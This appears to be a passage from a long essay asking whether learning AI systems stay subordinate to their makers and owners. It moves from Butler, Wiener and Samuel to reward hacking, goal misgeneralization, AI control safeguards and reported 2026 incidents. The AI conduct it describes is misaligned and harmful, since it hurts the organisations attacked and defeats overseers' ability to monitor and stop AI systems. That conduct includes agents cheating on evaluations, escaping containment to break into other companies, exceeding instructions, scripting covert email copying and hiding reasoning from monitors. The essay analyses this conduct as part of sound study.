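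Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, a novel about an imaginary country, Butler gave the argument to a scholar who persuades his readers to destroy most of their machines. Another scholar in the book replies that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has a longer arm. This is a fair description of a spade, but it fits a power loom less well because the weaver who tended the loom did not own it and could not use it for his own purposes.

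The cotton mills provide some evidence for Butler. Henry Ashworth, a mill owner, said that a labourer who puts down his spade makes eighteen pence worth of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill does the same to capital that cost £100,000. Marx explained that a machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years does as much work as one that runs 8 hours a day for fifteen, but pays back its cost in half the time, before a better model can make it obsolete. An owner might therefore feel pressure to keep his mill open late into the evening because of what he had spent on his looms.

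The pressure to run the looms late came from competitors who might buy better machines, and from the money the owner had tied up in his own. Butler's word "servitude" is misleading here because a servant has a master with aims of his own, and the looms had none. When people do become dependent on machines, whoever controls the machines gains power, as a mill owner does in a town with no other work.

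People's dependence on a machine is better treated as a weakening of their command over it than as the basis for a sixth sense of "subordinate". If a machine were subordinate only when people could manage without it, a steam pump that keeps a mine from flooding would fail the test, even though it does nothing but lift water when someone lights the boiler. The miners can still stop the pump, but they will lose the mine if they do. A manager who would lose £10,000 by stopping a machine will tolerate much worse faults than one who would lose £10.

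The loss can also be far greater for a whole society than for any one owner, so command over each machine does not amount to command over all of them together. During the American Civil War, Lancashire could not get enough raw cotton, and many of its mills stood idle. By the end of 1862, about half a million people in the county were living on poor relief or charity. A mill owner could have stopped a single loom at any time with little harm to anyone, but the county could not stop most of its looms without disaster.

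Something similar is true of purpose. Each improvement Butler describes serves somebody, or nobody would pay for it, but no one chooses where the improvements together lead. He expected people to build machines that could reproduce, simply because such machines would be useful. This is the most persuasive argument in his letter, and it holds even if every machine is subordinate to its owner in all five senses.

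Butler's conclusion still goes too far, because people who depend on their machines too much to destroy them may be able to change how they use them. In 1847, sixteen years before his letter, Parliament passed a law limiting the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. Mill owners had warned that shorter hours would ruin them, but the industry kept growing.

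## Whether designers still determine what a learning system does

The makers of a power loom designed its movements, knew what it would do and chose its purpose, so there was little reason to distinguish the three. With a learning system, they can be separate. For example, the makers may choose the goal, but the system may find a way of pursuing it that they neither wrote nor foresaw.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's pupil

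In 1843, Ada Lovelace considered how much a machine could do on its own in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never finished. The engine was to take its instructions from punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom. Lovelace wrote that it "weaves algebraical patterns just as the Jacquard-loom weaves flowers and leaves", and that it had "no pretensions whatever" to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

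The person who specified each of the engine's operations would know its method in advance, but Lovelace did not mean that people would also know every result. Her longest note sets out, operation by operation, how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many branches of mathematics. People would build such an engine to get answers they did not already have.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought it was a mistake to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. This is a good point about prediction, but it doesn't address whether the designer determines what a machine does, since Turing could be surprised by instructions he had written himself.

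Turing's proposal for a learning machine does affect design. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments. In ordinary programming, people try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The child machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing therefore distinguished knowing how a machine works from knowing what it will do.

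### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, that people could lose control of learning machines. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program was one of the main examples, replied in the same journal that this was impossible.

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had raised this worry before. Vice reprints his 1949 warning that every degree of independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". By 1960 the subject was less remote. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

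Wiener argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was answering the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's predictions. Wiener answered that the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas the new ones did some thinking and communicating.

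Wiener's evidence came from games. The simplest game-playing program scores each move with fixed weights, so an opponent soon learns how it plays. A learning program periodically analyses past games to find the weights that would best have distinguished wins from losses, so a tactic that once beat it may later fail. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat its author at draughts. He concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

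Wiener's argument about speed applies even to a machine with no originality. He accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but the machine may have finished its task by then. He compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, being able to switch off a machine does not help an owner who cannot tell when to do so. A bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

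Wiener also feared that people would give a machine the wrong purpose. A machine could not learn to fight a nuclear war from experience, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after machinery kills the son. Wiener wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better give it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

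Wiener compared the problem to slavery. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This comparison is the weakest part of his case, because a clever slave had wishes of his own before anyone gave him an order, and Wiener did not explain why a machine would acquire wishes by becoming better at its task.

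Samuel's reply appeared that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

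According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, change how they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But he insisted that no machine could do any of this until somebody had shown it how to proceed.

Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain. He thought the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds other people's estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection. This seems to be a mistake. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, which would come to:

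10¹⁰ × $0.05 + 10¹² × $0.01 = $10.5 billion

Even with 10,000 connections for every cell, the cost would be about $1 trillion, so money was a much weaker obstacle than the article suggests. The lack of knowledge about the brain's wiring was a better reason for doubt, but engineers have since built large networks that learn without copying that wiring.

### What Samuel told his program and what it learned

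Samuel chose draughts, or checkers as Americans call it, because its rules are simple but no computer of the time could search the whole game. He estimated that a complete search would involve 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and that a machine examining three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. His program looked a few moves ahead instead, and gave each position it reached a score:

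score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* measures some feature of the position, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent, and each *w* is that feature's weight. The program made the move that would lead to the best score if its opponent always chose the reply that was worst for the program.

Samuel gave his checkers program a list of features that he described as redundant and incomplete. The program worked out most of the weights by playing, sometimes against itself, and could also determine whether a feature was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours, it played better than he did.

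Samuel specified that having more pieces than the opponent is good, rather than leaving the program to learn it. If he had reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would have tried to get rid of its pieces, and practice would only have made it better at this "give-away" game. More learning could not have corrected the error, because the learning procedure did not change the sign. Samuel regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

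Samuel's checkers program was weaker than its reputation suggested. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a good amateur, and commentators admired one of its last moves as a masterstroke. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which checks the game with the much stronger program Chinook, calls that move a terrible blunder that would have let Nealey draw if he had noticed. But Wiener's point holds even for a mediocre program, because if it regularly beats its author, he cannot have told it which moves to make.

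Wiener was therefore right about design, because nobody chose the weights that determined the program's moves. He was also right about prediction, at least during a game, since Samuel could not have worked out the program's next move in the time it took to play it. Samuel was right about purpose, since the program played to win at draughts because he had set it to, and it would have played to lose if he had set it to do that instead.

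Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is true if "in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the games played. In that sense, all of Euclid's theorems are already in his axioms, but someone who accepts the axioms may still need years to find a theorem. Read this way, the claim is too weak to show that the programmer is in control.

The disagreement was also narrower than its tone suggests. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) endorsed its view that the danger of machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than an independent will. He called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. But the bottle factory and the war game both fit that description, and neither machine needs a will. The two men really disagreed about whether people would notice their own mistakes in time.

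### Methods that nobody specified

Samuel knew he could instead have started with a randomly connected network and trained it with rewards and punishments, hoping it could learn almost anything. He judged his own approach much more efficient, because the networks engineers could then build were tiny compared with animals' nervous systems. Modern learning systems follow the approach he put aside, and their designers specify much less of what the systems do.

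| | Samuel's program | AlphaZero | AI agent trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Fixed by the rules of draughts | Fixed by the rules of the game | Open-ended, within the tools people provide |
| Features that matter | Listed by Samuel | Learned | Learned |
| Weight of each feature | Mostly learned | Learned | Learned |
| What counts as success | Set by Samuel | Set by the rules | Set by people's tests and ratings |

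The best-known example of a learned method comes from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Commentators wondered if its move 37 in the second game was an error. The program had learned from human games and from playing itself, and it estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. It played the move anyway because its own evaluation favoured it, and it went on to win the game.

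AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying records of human games. In chess, it often sacrificed pieces for a lasting advantage in position. Samuel had to build into his program the assumption that pieces were worth having, whereas AlphaZero learned their value and when to sacrifice them.

Games might be a special case because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, so an example from mathematics is more useful. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 49. In 2025 DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program and a computer scores the results.

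The saving grows when a computer splits a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, splits each block in the same way, and so on. A matrix with 1,024 rows takes five rounds of splitting:

49⁵ ≈ 282 million multiplications

48⁵ ≈ 255 million multiplications

That is about 10 per cent fewer multiplications, although the time saved also depends on the additions and on the machine. AlphaEvolve had improved the program that found the new method, so DeepMind's engineers wrote neither the method nor the final version of the program. But they had decided that fewer multiplications were better, and any mathematician can check the answer.

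Engineers specify how a learning system should learn, not what it should do in each situation. A defender of Samuel could say that they still designed its behaviour indirectly, since they wrote the training procedure and chose the score, and they do deserve credit for the result. But a breeder shapes a horse in a similar way without designing its behaviour. Engineers have much more control than a breeder, because they can inspect and change every parameter, but they seldom know which one to change. Learning systems mostly fail the design test because their makers wanted methods they could not have written themselves.

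### How much prediction is left

The developers of a learning system can often predict its behaviour only statistically. They may know that a model gets 99 in 100 questions right without knowing which ones it will get wrong.

Even a perfect test record proves less than it seems to. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

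With *p* at 0.003 and *n* at 1,000, this is about 0.05. After 1,000 tests without a mistake, developers who want 95 per cent confidence therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is harder to ensure for an AI agent because its earlier steps partly determine the situations it faces later.

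A system can be reliable in general and still fail unexpectedly, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol. Its makers correctly expected it to win the match, which it did by four games to one. But in the fourth game, Lee played a move to which the program had assigned a very low probability, and it responded with a series of poor moves and lost. Its makers had not foreseen that this position would defeat it.

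Interpretability research may restore some of the understanding that designers lose when a system learns its own methods. Researchers in this field try to work out from the numbers inside a network how it reaches its answers. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the answer while another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one, so developers cannot rely on a model's own account of its method.

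Other researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and used them to set chess problems for four grandmasters, who did better on similar problems after studying the program's solutions. So people can come to understand a method that nobody designed, but usually only after the system is already using it, as with the grandmasters. Anthropic's researchers said their approach gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

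A network with billions of parameters may have no description as short as Maxwell's equations for the governor. Interpretability is more likely to help people trace a known failure to its cause than to let them foresee everything a model will do. It also does little to solve Wiener's problem that machines can act faster than people can check them, unless a computer can do the checking while the system runs. People would then have to trust that computer.

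### When the score and the purpose differ

Suppose a learning system controls the speed and settings of a loom. Its designers want a lot of sound cloth. Each hour, the system gains one point for every yard it weaves and loses five for every fault a camera records. The figures below are invented.

| Method | Yards | Faults | Faults recorded | Score | Score if the camera saw every fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
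| Weave steadily | 20 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Weave fast | 26 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Weave fast, with all faults at the edge | 26 | 4 | 0 | 26 | 6 |

The camera does not cover the edge of the cloth. Early in training, the system has tried only the first two methods, and the score ranks them correctly, so the designers have good reason to think they chose a good objective. Then the system happens to find settings that push the faults to the edge, and from that point training favours worse cloth. The objective has not changed, but the system has become good enough at raising the score to expose the flaw.

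A heavier penalty seems the obvious remedy, but it may not work. Let *k* be the number of points lost per recorded fault and *q* the share of edge faults that the camera records. The third method beats steady weaving whenever:

26 − 4*qk* > 20 − *k*

or equivalently *k*(4*q* − 1) < 6. With a penalty of 5, the camera has to catch at least 55 per cent of the edge faults to remove the advantage. If it catches a quarter of them or fewer, the left-hand side is never above zero, and no penalty is heavy enough. When it catches none, a heavier penalty makes matters worse, because only the steady weaver ever pays it. The designers need a better camera, and before that they need to realise that something is wrong.

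Researchers call it reward hacking when a learning system raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

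Samuel had met a mild form of the same problem. With two kings against one, a player can nearly always win, so once his program had stored these positions, it scored all of them as wins. The scores then did not favour moves that won quickly over moves that wasted time. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every extra move needed to reach the position, so that the program took shorter routes when it was winning and longer ones when it was losing. He reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

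Reward hacking now makes it harder to measure what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

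The treatment of cheating matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in 30, fails in 40 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if those attempts are left out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above half, so the time horizon would extend beyond these tasks only if cheating counted as success. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate can move the horizon a long way.

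These figures are poor evidence of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can manage, but fairly good evidence that it cheated often enough to matter. They do not show how often it would cheat in ordinary work, where the tasks and instructions are different.

Wiener thought failures of this kind happen because people do not communicate their whole purpose to the machine. That explanation fits the boat race, since the program had no concept of a race, but it fits language models less well. METR reported in 2025 that when it asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, whether one of the model's cheating solutions matched what the user intended, the model answered that it did not. The model could state the purpose correctly, but training had not made that purpose determine what it did. Explaining the task more clearly would therefore not always solve the problem.

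The test for whether a system is subordinate in purpose was whether its ends come from people. The boat program passes if the test is read literally, because people wrote the score it was raising. But an owner wants a subordinate machine to serve the purpose he had in mind, and the boat program did not. Samuel's argument shows only that the score came from people, which doesn't help the owner if the score is wrong.

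### Whether choosing a method is choosing an end

One can accept all this and still argue that the machine chooses only the methods, while people choose the ends. This is the modern form of Samuel's reply, and his "subsidiary intentions" are what programmers now call subgoals. The argument is plausible for AlphaZero, which chose some surprising moves but did not choose which game to play.

A system chooses, in the sense used here, if it has several options, compares them by some standard, and would have taken a different one had the comparison come out differently. Samuel's program did this, unlike a power loom. A steam-engine governor did not choose either, because it responded to the engine's speed without comparing alternatives. This weaker sense of "choose" does not require consciousness. People usually choose consciously, and nobody knows whether any machine is conscious. Consciousness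 would matter for whether a machine can suffer or deserve blame, but not for whether the designer or the machine's own comparison settled what happened.

Samuel would have objected that this makes human choice look mechanical too, one of the two beliefs he thought his opponents were forced into. Some of his colleagues were happy to accept it. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, thought a person was exactly as determinate as a computer. The weaker sense of "choose" does not depend on who was right.

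One test of whether a subgoal has become an end is whether the system keeps pursuing it after it stops serving the original goal. John Stuart Mill pointed out in 1861 that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it for its own sake. Money has become an end for a miser who will not spend a shilling to save his own health.

Samuel's program partly fails this test. He described the less important terms in its score as intermediate goals on the way to winning. If the program could see a win within the few moves it looked ahead, it would take the win even if that meant losing pieces. Otherwise it played for pieces and position, whether or not they led to a win. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* notes that experienced players thought its main weakness was the lack of a "deep objective". So the intermediate goals governed most of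 its play. But Samuel had listed them himself, so a person had still chosen what the program pursued.

Learning can also produce such a goal without anyone having listed it. In a 2022 study of "goal misgeneralization", researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had not simply broken down.

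The reward in CoinRun was correct, because the researchers wanted the program to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. The program began running to the right as a method of getting the coin, and continued when this no longer served that goal. By Mill's test, running to the right had become an end, though only in the sense that it organised what the program did. This is better evidence against the defence than reward hacking, because here nobody had asked for what the program pursued. The experiment also gives some grounds for optimism, because the researchers found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common.

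Some methods are also useful for so many goals that a capable system might adopt them whatever its task. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because it could achieve little without resources and nothing once it was off. These would be means to its existing goal rather than new goals, but an owner who could not switch the system off would still have reason to worry. How far today's systems behave this way is an empirical question, and the argument assumes that they plan consistently enough for such reasons to affect them.

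The defence has another weakness, even when nothing goes wrong. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Yet a patient who leaves all the means to the doctor has handed over nearly every decision that matters, including how much pain to risk for how much benefit. So the fact that someone chooses only the means does not show that they are subordinate.

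The broader the goal, the more an AI agent decides when it chooses a method. A company that asks an agent to fix the bug in its payroll program leaves it little to decide. If the company asks it to reduce the cost of customer complaints, the agent could fix what people complain about or make it harder to complain. Either could achieve the stated goal, and the company probably cares more about which one the agent picks than about the goal itself.

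## Whether owners still command, profit from and answer for the machine

A company may not be able to foresee how its AI agent will reduce complaints, but it may still be able to restrict the agent, switch it off and keep the money it saves. A horse's owner was in much the same position. Learning systems could therefore fail the tests of design and prediction and still be subordinate in terms of command and property. Those two probably matter most to the people who pay for the systems.

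### Control without approving every step

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people imagine control too narrowly, as either a person approving every action a system takes or developers training the system to have good aims and then trusting it. Checking every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so supervisors start approving without looking, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that training alone can make a system safe, so they look for methods between these extremes.

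Other branches of engineering already supply many safeguards. Auditors test a system before people rely on it and again at intervals. Monitoring software tracks the system and alerts a person when it detects signs of a problem. A fail-safe puts a faulty system into a harmless state, and a circuit breaker halts it when some measurement crosses a limit. Security engineers give each program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Designers can also make actions reversible.

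In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes an April 2026 accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. A key without permission to delete anything, or a week's delay before deletions took effect, would have kept the damage minor.

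A self-stopping loom contains a simple circuit breaker, but it has an easier job than the safeguards around an AI agent. Threads break at random, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may try one way round it after another. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100, independently, so that a single attempt gets past both with a probability *p* of 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

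1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

After 1,000 attempts this is about 10 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because an agent can learn from its failures. Computer security has long dealt with human intruders who do the same, but an agent starts inside the system with some access. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to view AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

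### Supervising machines for a living

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing part of their working lives controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this with factories, where people once supplied the physical force and now watch assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Mule minders and power-loom weavers were early examples of workers who supervised machines.

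They also cite Karen Levy's account of lorry drivers, who check their loads, inspect and repair their vehicles, talk to customers and handle paperwork. This is good evidence that automated driving would not remove the whole job. But most of these tasks are not supervision. A driver who straps down freight is doing work that the machine can't yet do.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises the harder question of what work people would move to if machines did mental work as well as physical work. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work. Supervising an AI system is also mental work, and at the software company whose engineers had to double their output, automated review overtook human review within months.

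The amount of supervision people do also depends on how good the monitoring software is. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 go beyond what the company allows. The software catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

A company's software for monitoring AI agents might raise about 10,000 false alarms and 100 real ones a day. If one person can check 100 alarms a day, the company needs about 101 people. If better software cuts the false alarms to a tenth, it needs only about 11. Supervision can therefore provide a great many jobs only if monitoring stays fairly poor or the number of agents grows faster than monitoring improves.

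### Agents that overstepped their limits in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. OpenAI later called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, which makes the episode closely similar to reward hacking.

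Some incidents took much longer to come to light. An attack in May forced RubyGems, which distributes software packages, to suspend new registrations. Independent researchers later linked it to a large group of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI agents searching US government websites also went beyond their instructions, in one case posting public information from the financial regulator elsewhere on the internet. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company disclosed these incidents in late September.

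Other developers have had similar problems. KPBS reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta have found their systems hacking into places they should not have. Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's cases dated back to April, but that the company disclosed them only at the end of July. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British evaluation in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

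Ordinary users have complained too. NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, counted 31 attempts in five days by two xAI agents to open apps on its employees' accounts. One employee had told the agent four times not to act on its own. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that none of the attempts reached employee data. NewCore has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, but the claim is specific enough for xAI to check.

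California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that this does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outside organisations, and the state has not proved its allegations in court. Outsiders cannot calculate how often this happened per test, because the number of tests is not public.

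### What the owners lost and what they kept

OpenAI halted training after the July attack and again in September. It also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. The company could take these steps because it still has some command over its systems, but the incident that led to the September pause showed that this command was incomplete.

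On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, which its task did not permit. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but continued for about two and a half hours, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes as the failure of a kill switch. Wiener had warned about this kind of delay. A model that took one action every ten seconds could take about 900 actions in that time.

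Commanding a machine involves setting its limits, noticing when it crosses them, stopping it in time and deciding whether it runs again. On 20 September OpenAI's limits and automatic stop both failed, but its monitoring worked, and the company did not resume training its most capable models until 1 October. A mill owner rarely had to consider these abilities separately, because a loom could not leave the building and anyone nearby could hear it running.

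The pause is weaker evidence of command than it looks. OpenAI stopped a process on its own computers, and there are no reports that an agent tried to prevent this. But OpenAI could not undo what its agents had already done on other people's systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, said in November that the agents behind the July attack had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing. If he is right, a company may not always find it simple to shut down even its own machines.

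A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI did stop its agents, so nothing like a permanent loss of control occurred in 2026. But the company discovered a break-in six days late, which means it was not reliably constraining them.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it resumed training. It barred internet access and set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

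On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If so, a safeguard had created a new problem, much as better workmanship could make an engine with a governor less steady.

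Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about whether their companies can safely release their most advanced internal models. Unnamed sources told Axios that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning from human monitors. Outsiders cannot check this claim. If it is true, monitoring will become harder, because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down.

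Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI dealt with its failures with the ordinary methods they recommend. They also expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That expectation is less secure, because OpenAI ran the July test but the break-in happened at another company.

### Losing command while every off-switch works

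Owners' command could weaken even if no AI escapes and every off switch works. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies which insist on strict human oversight will lose out to companies that let AI make decisions faster and more cheaply. An owner who switched off the AI might then go out of business. This extends Butler's point about dependence from physical work to decisions.

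Whether an owner keeps a human check depends partly on who bears the cost of mistakes. Suppose a check costs £2, and that one decision in 100 contains a mistake that the check would catch and that would otherwise cost £500. Each check then prevents £5 of losses on average. If the company bears a share *s* of the losses, checking saves it money only when:

*s* × £5 > £2

A company that bears all the losses will keep the check, but one that bears only a fifth of them will drop it, because it would spend £2 to save itself £1. The company that drops the check can then undercut its more careful competitors.

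Regulation can change this calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American steamboat operators, mines, meatpackers and airlines all went through periods of sacrificing safety to compete, which ended when regulation made companies bear the costs. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence, or Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product.

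Making companies pay for mistakes would not always keep people involved. If AI improves until a £2 human check catches a mistake in only one decision in 1,000, each check prevents an average of 50p in losses, and even a company that bears every loss will drop it. Each company's choice may be sensible, but over time fewer people would have the practice they need to judge whether the AI's decisions were good.

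Kulveit and colleagues also argue more broadly that economies and governments serve people because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI companies could use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

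In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on shares or benefits but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people still did some essential work, those people would keep the influence that comes from being needed.

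History also complicates the argument, because being needed is not enough to give people power and is not always necessary for it. The British cotton industry depended heavily on its workers in 1820, yet few of them could vote. Pensioners in modern democracies do little paid work, but governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no democracy has yet had an electorate whose work was mostly unnecessary. The pressure they describe is real, but how strong it will become can only be forecast.

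### Who gets paid when a machine replaces a worker

A mill owner in 1830 typically owned his looms, sold the cloth and kept what was left after paying for labour, yarn, coal and loans. When a business uses an AI agent, several companies usually share the mill owner's role.

| | What it owns | What it can stop | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner in 1830 | Looms, building and cloth | Any of his looms | Sells cloth |
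| AI developer | The model's parameters | Any customer's access to the model | Charges for use |
| Cloud provider | The computers | Any computer it rents out | Charges for computing |
| Firm that rents a model | Its data and products | Its own agents | Sells more or spends less on wages |

Textile manufacturers sometimes divided ownership in similar ways. Arkwright charged others for the right to use his patented machines until a court cancelled his remaining patent in 1785. Small weaving firms in Lancashire later rented "room and power" in sheds whose owners ran the steam engine. But a manufacturer who had bought a loom could keep using it without the maker's consent, whereas a firm that rents an AI model can use it only as long as the developer allows, unless the developer has published the parameters for anyone to use.

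Who gains depends largely on competition. Suppose a company spends £100,000 a year on clerks and replaces them with AI agents that cost it £30,000. The developer pays £18,000 of this to a cloud provider. The company at first keeps the £70,000 it saves as profit, but if its competitors do the same and cut their prices, customers will receive most of the saving. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can raise its price towards £100,000 and take the saving. If computers are scarce, cloud providers and chip manufacturers can charge more. The clerks gain only as customers, as shareholders or through taxes on the profits.

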